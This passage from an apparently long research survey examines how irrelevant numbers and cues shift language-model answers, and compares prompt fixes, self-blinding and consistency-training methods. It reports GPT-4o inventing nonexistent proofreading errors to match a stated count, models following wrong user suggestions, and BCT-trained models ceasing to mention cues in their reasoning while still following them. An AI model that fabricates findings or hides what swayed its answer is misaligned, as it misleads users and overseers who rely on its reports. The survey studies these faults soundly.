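The largest shift towards a number in the prompt was in a proofreading test. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, six models looked for errors in 123 essay passages, each containing three to seven. One version of the prompt said the passage had two more errors than it did, and another said two fewer, so the two claims were always four errors apart.

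GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported between 3.28 and 3.74 more errors with the higher figure, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The prompt stated the figure as a fact and asked the model to find that many errors, so it was not an irrelevant anchor. Some of the shift may come from following that instruction rather than from a change in the model's estimate of how many errors the text contained.

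Even so, the models should not have invented errors to reach the stated count. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it repeated that one and added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A low count can also hide errors. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when the prompt gave no count, but only two when the prompt gave a count of two.

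Stating the correct number of errors did not help much either. On 83 of the passages, the models also wrote a corrected text, which the researchers compared with corrections by human annotators. Giving the true count raised the score for reporting the right number of errors by 0.22 on average, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

The error counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted by only 0.21 and 0.14. But both models' counts were two to three too low in every version, including the one that gave the true count. The small shifts therefore don't show that the models could distinguish a false count from a true one.

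### Doses and clinical risks

Very few published tests, if any, seem to have put a wrong or irrelevant number in a request for a dose or a clinical risk. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on a related subject, whether a person could safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine, and found that adding facts from the drug's label improved accuracy in all eight. But the model needs those facts to answer, and the answer is a judgement about safety rather than an amount.

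Martínez and Martínez point out that clinicians also use "anchoring" for the influence of a triage label or another doctor's first impression, and medical studies often test this kind of influence rather than the effect of an irrelevant number. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) added sentences that favoured a wrong diagnosis to exam questions, and all six models they tested became less accurate. This shows that a misleading suggestion can affect a choice between diseases, but not how far a room number or a mistaken order would shift a dose. A test like the one with the invented drug brelvatine could measure that directly.

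### Where the shifts were large

The anchoring index puts most of these results on one scale.

| Decision | What the number was | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt price after a challenge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | A colleague's or adviser's suggestion, 20% from the usual price | About 1 |
| Error count, GPT and Claude models | A count stated as fact | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| T-shirt price without a challenge | The same kind of suggestion | 0.45 and 0.69 |
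| Score for one summary, GPT-4.1 | A random score presented as genuine | 0.27 |
| Smartwatch price, five models | Unclear | 0 to 0.13 |
| Prison sentence, Jev | The sum of two dice | 0.05 |
| Error count, Gemini models | A count stated as fact | 0.04 and 0.05 |

Excluding the Gemini results and the smartwatch test, where the meaning of the number is unclear, the shifts in the table were largest where the number looked most like evidence or an instruction, and smallest for the dice. A model that used evidence well would produce the same order. But the tests used different models and tasks, so the order may reflect the tasks more than how well the models judge relevance. None of the tests gave one model the same number from both a random device and a reliable source, so source selectivity can't be calculated for any of these decisions.

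Several studies found low figures for Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates did not shift in the smartwatch test, Gemini 3 Flash barely responded to suggested T-shirt prices, and in Jhang's factual questions Gemini 3.8 Flash adjusted its answers less towards a reliable source than GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Each result has another possible explanation, but together they suggest that these models may give less weight to any number a user supplies. That would make them less sensitive to irrelevant numbers, such as a ticket number, but also to useful ones, such as the figure in a surveyor's report.

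## Diagnosing a shift and reducing it without retraining

If a test shows that irrelevant numbers shift a model's estimates, the tester can look for the estimates most at risk and try to protect them by changing the prompt or the way a program runs the model. A good fix lowers the anchoring index for irrelevant numbers without weakening the model's response to informative ones. Most experiments on fixes have measured only the response to irrelevant numbers.

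### Low confidence as a warning sign

Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's confidence in its unanchored answer predicts how much an anchor will change that answer. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 50 questions from OpAQ. In one example, the machine stopped on 64 or 79, and the question asked how old Gandhi was when he died. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and calculated the probabilities each model gave to nine possible answers for each prompt.

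They measure confidence as the highest of the nine probabilities without an anchor. They measure the shift as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If an anchor changes the probabilities of three answers from 60%, 30% and 10% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance is 0.20.

On average, the distance was about 0.04 lower for each additional standard deviation of confidence. After allowing for confidence, the accuracy of the unanchored answer made no detectable difference. A model that answers with high confidence that Gandhi died at 70 should therefore be less affected by the slot machine's number than one that gives the correct age, 78, with low confidence. The main results were the same with 99 questions.

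Part of this link is arithmetic. If an anchor halves the odds of the model's favourite answer, a probability of 50% falls to 33%, but a probability of 95% falls only to about 90%. An anchor may therefore affect a confident model internally as much as an unsure one without changing its answer. Low confidence is a useful warning sign either way, because the user sees only the answer.

Post-training seemed to strengthen the link between confidence and distance, but the evidence that instruction training did so comes mainly from Qwen. In the combined data, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence lowered the distance by only 0.01 in the two base models, which had no post-training, compared with 0.08 in the two instruction-following versions and 0.07 in two versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The base models' result was weak largely because their confidence levels were not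 comparable. When Owusu and Feldman analysed each model separately, the figure for Llama was about 0.05 both before and after instruction training, while Qwen's rose from 0.02 to 0.08.

High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones did, but the two were not always equally far from the truth. For example, 79 is one year above Gandhi's age at death, while 64 is 14 years below it. The distance used to measure the change in probabilities also ignores its direction. In the instruction-following Qwen model, high anchors raised the average answer on 86% of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 50%, no better than chance. Some of the measured shift was probably general instability, which is a good reason to score high and low anchors separately.

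To apply these findings, an insurer could ask the model about each roof several times without a ticket number and have a person review the estimates that vary most. The model's accuracy on past roofs might not show which estimates those are.

### Tracing the number through the network

The same researchers and Sarah Wiegreffe examined the internals of four of these models in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They converted 100 OpAQ questions to multiple choice, with nine options, labelled A to I, that always included the right answer and both anchors. In the control prompts, they replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

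To track the anchor's effect, they compared the scores, or logits, that the model gives to two letters just before it answers:

m = score of the correct option − score of the option that matches the anchor

Suppose the right answer is 27 days and the anchor is 49. If the letters beside 27 and 49 have scores of 6 and 4, m is 2 and the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If the slot machine's 49 changes the scores to 5.5 and 5, m falls to 0.5 and the odds to about 1.6 to 1. The right answer still has the higher score, so checking only the chosen letter would not reveal the change.

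On average, m fell in all four models with both anchors. The average answers also moved towards the anchors, with anchoring indices of about 0.25 for the base Qwen model, 0.34 for its instruction-following version, and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two Llama models. The fall in m was only loosely related to the shift in the average answer, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.75.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the fall. The models' components include attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. The researchers ranked the components, and separately the connections between them, by estimated contribution to the change in m. To check a ranking, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything except the top-ranked parts with values from the anchored run. If those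 parts carry the anchor's effect, keeping them at their control values should restore m.

They repeated this with larger and larger selections and summarised the recovery in a score, which is close to 1 if a small selection restores m almost completely. Selections of components scored 0.36 to 0.71, selections of connections scored 0.84 to 0.97, and randomly chosen connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. Connections probably do better than components because they are a finer unit. Selecting an attention head includes all its links to later components, but only some of those links may carry the slot machine's number.

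Within a model, largely the same connections mattered for low and high anchors. About two-thirds of the top 5% were the same, and connections selected with one anchor restored m almost as well for the other. Connections transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-following version. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections restored 92% of the change in m, but the top 5% from the instruction-following version restored only 29%. A repair to particular connections would therefore need retesting after any further training.

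The important connections were also in different layers for each model family, in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. The Llama result fits *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, which used causal tracing and found an early effect in a Llama model.

These results may not apply to open-ended estimates. When 49 appears in both the prompt and a list of options, the model can match the two, but it has no such list when it must produce its own number. The study also used only slot-machine numbers. If relevant numbers, such as a surveyor's figure, pass through the same connections, blocking those connections would make the model ignore evidence as well.

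### Suppressing attention heads

In *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), Takenami (武並), Huang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal processing to reduce anchoring. They used the price negotiations from Takenami and colleagues' earlier study, with Qwen2.5-32B as both buyer and seller.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. For each of the model's 2,560 heads, the researchers subtracted the average weight on the buyer's target price from the average weight on the seller's opening price. They compared this difference in negotiations with and without a warning to the buyer about the seller's tactic, and selected the ten heads in which the warning reduced it most. They then multiplied those heads' output weights by 0.01, which removed almost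 all of the heads' output.

The table shows the results of 130 new negotiations. A score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, 0 means it paid the highest price it should accept, and a negative score means it paid more than that.

| Buyer | Ordinary negotiation | Seller told to open high | Seller told to open high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
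| Ten selected heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

Suppressing the selected heads improved the buyer's score by 0.13 when the seller opened high, but also by 0.06 in ordinary negotiations. The seller's high opening lowered the unchanged buyer's score by 0.46 and the altered buyer's by 0.39, so the altered buyer was only slightly less sensitive to it. Individual results varied by about 0.6 around each average, so a difference this small is uncertain. The warning alone improved the score by 0.21, but it requires someone to know that the seller is using the tactic.

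Scores on two general tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, hardly changed. 武並 and colleagues conclude that the method leaves other abilities intact, but neither test measures whether a model uses numbers properly when they are evidence. A model acting as a buyer may miss a good deal if it pays less attention to the seller's opening price, which is partly evidence. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of commercial models cannot apply it.

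### Telling the model to ignore the number

Telling the model to disregard the number adds only a sentence to the prompt. Lou and Sun tried this on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 12 questions from a forecasting game. Each prompt contained a past figure, such as last Sunday's temperature, and another player's high or low prediction. In the instruction, they described the prediction as an expert's answer and told the model to ignore it.

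They also tried three forms of reasoning, in which the model worked step by step, stated general principles before answering, or reflected on its answer and corrected it. The table shows the median anchoring index over the 12 questions, calculated from the average shifts in their results.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.88 | 0.94 |
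| Principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reflection | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of these made much difference. With the usual prompt, a high index is not necessarily a fault, because an expert's prediction is evidence, but the index should be 0 when the prompt says to ignore that prediction. The attempts may have failed partly because the rest of the prompt still encouraged the model to use the hints. Both models are also well behind current ones.

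Kapetanovic and colleagues tested similar instructions on GPT-4.1 when it scored a summary about relativity. In one prompt, they warned the model to judge the text only by the scoring criteria and to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details. In another, they required it to analyze each criterion separately before giving a score.

| Prompt | Score with no history | Average score with history | Drop | Anchoring index | Extra tokens |
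|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 0.27 | None |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 6% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 18% |

With the warning, the model gave about the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the anchoring index fell to about 0. But the history still lowered the score by nearly half a point from the unanchored baseline. Without that baseline, a tester comparing only high and low anchors would have concluded that the warning worked.

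The warning worked better with categories. On 219 marketing messages that an older model had classified correctly, adding a wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. The added labels were always wrong, so this test does not show how the warning affects accuracy when the earlier label is right.

An instruction to ignore something can also make answers worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It compared answers to prompts that mentioned the person's race and gender with answers to prompts that did not. The table shows the average difference in the log-odds of "yes". A difference of 1.34 would raise a probability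 of 50% to 79%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, but they moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the information. They also tended to make "yes" more likely for everyone. To follow such an instruction, a model has to predict its answer to a different prompt, and neither model did this well. The experiment did not involve numbers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to anchors. It still shows that a tester should compare the answers with those from a prompt that omits the information.

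### Longer reasoning and restating the numbers

The step-by-step prompts in these experiments had little effect on anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they nearly doubled GPT-4.1's anchoring index on the one summary, possibly because writing about the earlier score increased its influence.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's tests either. The models often reasoned past their token limits. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded a 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did so in 52%, so Kraishan compared each model's bias with the number of tokens it actually used.

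DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 reasoning tokens per answer at the higher limits, so the user paid for a lot of text without a measurable benefit. The experiment did not test much longer reasoning, such as an agent might do over several hours.

Kraishan also added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the shift on all five anchoring questions, but the average reduction was only 1.5% of the response scale (ranging from 0.4% to 3.6% by question), compared with an initial shift of about 16%. Two of the seven models did not improve, and with only five questions the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth testing, but even if the effect is real, about nine-tenths of the anchoring remains. Restating a number also does not help the model decide whether it is relevant, and the experiment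 included no informative numbers, so it could not show whether the instruction changed the model's response to evidence.

Asking a model for several estimates is another way to make it consider alternatives. Jhang's five-estimate format had no clear effect on anchoring and nearly halved two models' response to good advice.

### Showing a high and a low anchor

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions in one prompt. The table shows the average answers to four of the 12 questions. The single-anchor answers come from the version with step-by-step reasoning.

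| No anchor | First anchor only | Second anchor only | Both anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 13.52 | 8.73 | 10.07 |
| 68.00 | 75.73 | 60.90 | 68.53 |
| 16.00 | 19.50 | 22.76 | 22.00 |
| 234,700 | 522,600 | 381,525 | 453,543 |

On eight questions, including the first two in the table, the anchors were on opposite sides of the unanchored answer, and GPT-4 returned almost exactly that answer when given both. On the other four, both anchors were on the same side, and the answer remained far from the unanchored one. Every prompt also contained a relevant past figure, so GPT-4 may have succeeded on the eight questions by relying on that figure when the two predictions conflicted.

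Asking twice, with one anchor each time, and averaging the answers has a similar weakness. Suppose the unanchored estimate is b and an anchor X moves it a fraction k of the way, to b + k(X − b). The average of the answers with a high anchor H and a low anchor L is

b + k[(H + L)/2 − b]

The average of the two answers equals b only if b is halfway between the anchors. If a model would value a house at 500,000 without an anchor and k is 0.3, anchors of 600,000 and 1,000,000 produce answers of 530,000 and 650,000. Their average is 590,000, which is 90,000 above the unanchored estimate. To centre the anchors on that estimate, the user would need to know it already, and could then use it instead of the average.

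Centred anchors also fail if one has a stronger effect than the other, as in Owusu and Feldman's experiment. Suppose the unanchored estimate is 500,000. If k is 0.3 for an anchor of 600,000 and 0.1 for an anchor of 400,000, the answers are 530,000 and 490,000, and their average is 510,000.

The method is harmful when the first number is evidence. If a surveyor values the house at 600,000 and the report should get a weight of 0.5, the estimate should rise from 500,000 to 550,000. Adding an invented opposite figure of 400,000 and averaging the answers would bring the estimate back to 500,000 and cancel the surveyor's evidence.

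### Removing the number before the model sees it

A number that never enters the prompt cannot affect the estimate. If the insurer's software stores the ticket number in a separate field, a program can easily leave it out. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend also leaving out earlier review scores where the workflow allows it.

When the unwanted information is part of the text, a model can remove it. Christian and Mazor gave their two models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. In this method, which they call self-blinding, the model can rewrite the request without the biasing details, send it to the copy, and then give its own final answer.

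The fresh copy is essential. In another version, the original request stayed in the conversation, followed by a rewrite without race or gender, and the model was told to judge only the rewrite. Its answers were further from the truly blinded ones than when it received no instruction, with an average difference of 3.81 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.25 in GPT-4.1.

When the researchers supplied the answer from a correctly blinded copy, both models usually adopted it. This brought their final answers closer to the blinded ones than any other method did, and the answers no longer significantly favoured any group. But the models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases, and a third of its rewritten prompts in that condition still contained gendered pronouns.

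A model can also reject the blinded copy's answer. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, and the copy was not told which one was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A program can prevent the model from rejecting the verdict by returning the copy's answer directly. Self-blinding requires at least one additional call, so the user waits longer.

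Christian and Mazor did not test numerical anchors, which are often harder to identify than race or gender. A dosing request might contain a room number, a body weight and a pharmacist's recommendation. A program that deletes every number would remove the weight needed to calculate the dose, and one that deletes only numbers labelled as random would miss the room number. Deleting an anchor also leaves part of its effect in place if the conversation still contains an earlier answer that shifted towards it.

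Errors in removal can affect both how well a model ignores irrelevant numbers and how well it uses informative ones. Suppose a model's anchoring index is 0.3 for irrelevant anchors and 0.5 for informative numbers, and 0.5 is the correct weight. A filter that removes 90% of the irrelevant numbers and mistakenly removes 20% of the informative ones would lower the average indices to 0.03 and 0.4. Source selectivity would rise from 0.2 to 0.37, but the model would now give too little weight to evidence that it previously used correctly.

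Some numbers, such as a user's guess about the value of their own house, have no agreed amount by which they should shift an estimate. A program can ask the model for the estimate with and without the guess, in separate conversations, and show the user both results. The difference shows how far the guess moved the estimate, and the user, who knows what the guess was based on, can decide whether it deserved that much weight.

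## Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Removing an irrelevant number from a prompt works only if a program can identify the number. Consistency training instead trains the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it does to the same prompt without one. A cue is text that points towards one answer, such as a numerical anchor or a user's remark that the answer to a multiple-choice question is probably B.

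The developer starts with an ordinary question, the clean prompt, and makes a copy that contains a cue. The model answers the clean prompt. Further training then adjusts the model until it responds to the copy in the same way. A pair for the warehouse roof could look like this:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | A warehouse has a flat felt roof that is 14 years old. What is the probability that the owner will have to replace it within five years? |
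| The model's answer to the clean prompt | Probability: 25% |
| Copy with a cue | Ticket number 88. A warehouse has a flat felt roof that is 14 years old. What is the probability that the owner will have to replace it within five years? |
| Training target for the copy | Probability: 25% |

The developer doesn't need to know the right answer, because the training target is the model's own answer to the same question without the ticket number. The ticket numbers should fall above that answer about as often as below it. If they were always higher, the model could learn to answer below whatever number appeared in the prompt.

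### What each method matches

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to produce the same text whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They sampled the model's responses to ordinary questions, added to each question a suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The training set had 10,000 of these pairs and as many ordinary instructions, which were included to help the model keep its general abilities.

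They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when a cue pointed to it. The difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points for suggested answers, and from 43 to 27 on average for eight kinds of cue that were not in the training data. Some of this drop came from the extra training alone, because the differences also fell, to 16 and 38 points, in a control model trained on its own answers without any cues.

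Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the values that the network computes inside each layer as it reads the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first checked whether this could work by copying the values from a clean prompt into a run on the prompt with the cue. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT trains the model to produce those values itself, by minimising the average over layers l and tokens t of

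‖h(t, l, with cue) − h(t, l, clean)‖²

where h is the list of internal values for one token at one layer. The average covers only the tokens that follow the cue, since training on every token made the model behave erratically. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, and they warn that a model might learn to ignore too much information.

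*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced attention consistency training (AttCT), which trains each attention head to give earlier tokens the same weights in the copy as in the clean prompt. If a head concentrates on the roof's age in the clean prompt but divides its attention between the age and the ticket number in the copy, training pushes its weights towards those from the clean prompt.

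Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches only how often the model gives the cued answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sampled 128 responses to each version of a question and gave every response to the cued version a reward of

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, p₀ is the share when it is absent, and T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cued answer is B, and the model chooses it in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. A response of B then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and any other response gets 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with higher rewards more likely until p equals p₀.

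RMCT leaves the rest of the response free, which helps people who read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it. BCT penalises every departure from the clean response, including a mention of the cue. Imran and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. On questions where a cue still changed the answer, the models mentioned it much less often after BCT. After RMCT, they mentioned new kinds of cue at least about as often as before, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the training cue less. An insurer who checked a BCT-trained model's reasoning for ticket numbers could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that they no longer affected its estimates.

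### Applying the methods to numbers

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on multiple-choice questions, and there seems to be no published study of consistency training on numerical anchors. BCT would need no change in principle, but if the target is 25%, it treats answers of 26% and 90% as equally wrong. A single sampled answer may also be unusual for the model, so the developer should sample several for each clean prompt.

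Imran and colleagues describe a version of RMCT for graded answers but did not test it. It applies the reward formula to each possible answer separately and adds up the results. Suppose the model answers 20% in three-quarters of responses and 35% in the rest, but gives each answer half the time when the prompt includes a high ticket number. With that number in the prompt, a response of 20% gets a reward of 0.25 and a response of 35% gets −0.25. This version ignores the distance between answers, so the developer would probably have to group nearby values.

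*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* identified largely the same connections for high and low anchors, at least in multiple-choice tests, so the two may not need separate treatment.

### A comparison of the four methods

Each method had its own data, models and tests until October 2026, when Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared all four in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. A suggested answer, such as "I believe the best solution is B", preceded each question, and the models had to reply with a single letter. The suggestion was right for 239 questions.

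Harmful cue following means changing a right answer to match a wrong cue. The table shows how often this happened on new questions, as a share of those the model answered correctly without a cue. The new cues were of five kinds not used in training, such as an irrelevant fact about one option or an argument for it.

| Method | Gemma, suggested answer | Gemma, new cues | Llama, suggested answer | Llama, new cues |
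|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method made both models follow wrong suggestions less often, but the benefit carried over only partly to new cues. RMCT had the lowest rates, though its result for Gemma is partly misleading. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist cues for other letters. When adjusted for this bias, RMCT's result was only slightly better than BCT's on new cues for Gemma, but still clearly better for Llama.

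Gautam and colleagues reported that AttCT removed almost all of the effect on "held-out" tests. Gupta and colleagues found that those tests used new questions but repeated cue wordings from the training set, which explains why the two results differ.

### Correct cues lost their influence too

Earlier evaluations of the four methods used only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues also measured helpful cue following, in which a model changes a wrong answer to match a correct cue. They inserted cues into 400 new questions, using six wordings and four positions, and calculated how much each kind of cue following fell after training.

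| Method | Gemma, fall in helpful following | Gemma, fall in harmful following | Gemma, ratio | Llama, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38 points | 30 points | 1.26 | 3.55 |
| ACT | 31 points | 25 points | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| AttCT | 28 points | 21 points | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| RMCT | 42 points | 38 points | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if the ratio is 0.5 or less and harmful following falls by at least 5 points. No method came close to qualifying. The ratio for BCT on Llama is high, at 3.55, mainly because harmful following fell by only 4 points. The other ratios exceed 1 partly because the untrained models followed right cues more often, so that rate had further to fall. When they compared proportional falls instead, the ratios were between 0.84 and 1.06, except for BCT on Llama.

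Following helpful cues and following harmful cues are measured on different questions, so the researchers also tested both kinds of cue on the same questions. They chose questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue, then suggested either the right option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models adopted the right suggestion 58% to 66% of the time and the wrong one 56% to 59% of the time. After training, these rates were 5% to 24% and 4% to 17%. For each training method, the drops in the two rates differed by no more than 7 percentage points.

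The models may not have been wrong to ignore the suggestions. Right and wrong suggestions had the same wording, so a model could tell them apart only by what it knew about the question. In the training data, about 20% of the suggestions were right, compared with 25% for random guesses among four options. Ignoring them was therefore reasonable there, although real users' suggestions are often better than chance.

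The experiment shows that consistency training did not teach the models to recognise a correct suggestion. It also did not vary the source of a cue, as a test of source selectivity does, so it does not show whether a model that has learned to ignore ticket numbers would also ignore a surveyor's figure.

### Where the cue appears

During training, the cue always came before the question. The table shows how much of the harmful following each method removed when the cue appeared elsewhere. A negative figure means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original did.

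| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
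| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

The results for RMCT on Llama depended least on position. The figures for RMCT on Gemma are again due in large part to the model's preference for D. Under a stricter count, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end.

Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of harmful following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. So the greater strength of late cues in the original models doesn't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that the models process text in order. A cue at the start can affect how the model processes every word of the question, and ACT and AttCT train the model to prevent this. That training has little to correct when the cue comes at the end, because the cue can't affect the words before it.

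Gupta and colleagues also varied the position of the training cues, as Chua and colleagues had, by running BCT with cues at all four positions. This version removed 93% of harmful following of cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. The method was no more selective on either model. A developer who trained a model to ignore numerical anchors using only ticket numbers at the top of the prompt would need to test numbers in retrieved documents and closing remarks separately.

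### The attention heads that carry cues

In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues found a small group of attention heads through which cues influence the answer. Some, which they call readers, attend to the cued letter when the model is about to answer. Others, which they call writers, pass much of the cue's effect to the answer. The group already exists before post-training.

After consistency training, these heads still carried most of the cues that misled the models. The researchers took questions on which a trained model still followed a wrong cue and reran the prompt with these heads set to the values they have without the cue. Resetting seven heads in Gemma and three in Llama corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method. In the original models, the same change corrected 82% of errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers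 never corrected more than 12%.

Next, they copied blocks of attention layers from a trained model into the original model. With ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the heads. In Gemma, the reader heads attended about a fifth less to the suggested answer on questions that training had fixed, and almost as much as before on questions it had not fixed.

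A route that the model still uses could regain its full effect after later training. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training models on harmless instructions for 125 steps. Harmful following rose after every method, but it also rose in the original models, and the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from noise. It is unknown whether numerical anchors pass through the same attention heads.

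### Why training rewards ignoring good cues

Suppose the model gives answer y with probability q(y) on a clean prompt and p(y) on the copy. Averaged over many sampled answers, the quantity that BCT minimises is

−Σ q(y) log p(y)

This is smallest when p(y) equals q(y) for every answer, regardless of what the cue was or whether it was right. The other methods also score best when the cue has no effect on the values, weights or rates they compare. For a numerical estimate, that means an anchoring index of 0 for every kind of number in the training copies. For example, a copy might say that a surveyor put the roof's chance at 50%. If that report deserved a weight of 0.5, the estimate should rise from 25% to 37.5%, but the training target would still be 25%.

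The harm is greatest when the model's own answer is wrong. The suggested answer was right in 239 training questions, but Gemma's own answer differed from it on 144 of them and Llama's on 114. BCT therefore trained the models to reject a right answer in favour of a wrong one on about half of the 239 questions.

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by changing BCT's targets. Their version, Bayes-BCT, treats the cue as right with probability r. It starts with the probabilities the model gives the K options when the prompt has no cue. It multiplies the cued option's probability by r and each of the others by (1 − r)/(K − 1), rescales the results to add up to 1, and samples a target from them. With four options and an r of 0.8, a cued option that starts at 10% rises to 57%.

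On Gemma, Bayes-BCT with r set to 0.8 reduced helpful following by 28 points and harmful following by 19. Both reductions were smaller than with ordinary BCT, but the ratio of helpful to harmful reduction was worse, at 1.45. An r of 0.8 was also far too high for these data. Using the suggestions' actual accuracy of about 20% would have lowered the cued option's probability from 10% to 8%. A more basic problem is that Bayes-BCT applies the same r to every suggestion, so its targets contain no information about which suggestions are right.

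The other variant, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct answers to choose its training targets. It keeps the model's own answer when it is right, substitutes the correct answer when the model is wrong but the cue is right, and drops the question when both are wrong. On Gemma, it reduced helpful following by 24 points and harmful following by 23, a ratio of 1.06. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful following.

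Gold-gated BCT probably failed because the prompt still didn't indicate which suggestions were right. Dropping questions also changed the mix of right and wrong suggestions. Gemma's own answers were right about 45% of the time, so roughly 690 questions remained, and about 35% of their suggestions were right. The model could reduce its errors by following all suggestions slightly more, which would shrink both falls together. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time is more promising.

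### Models that already have the fault

Consistency training also assumes that the model's answers to clean prompts are good. Irpan and colleagues state this assumption, and in their experiments on harmful requests they kept only the prompts that the model had handled safely without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model's answers to clean prompts are already flawed.

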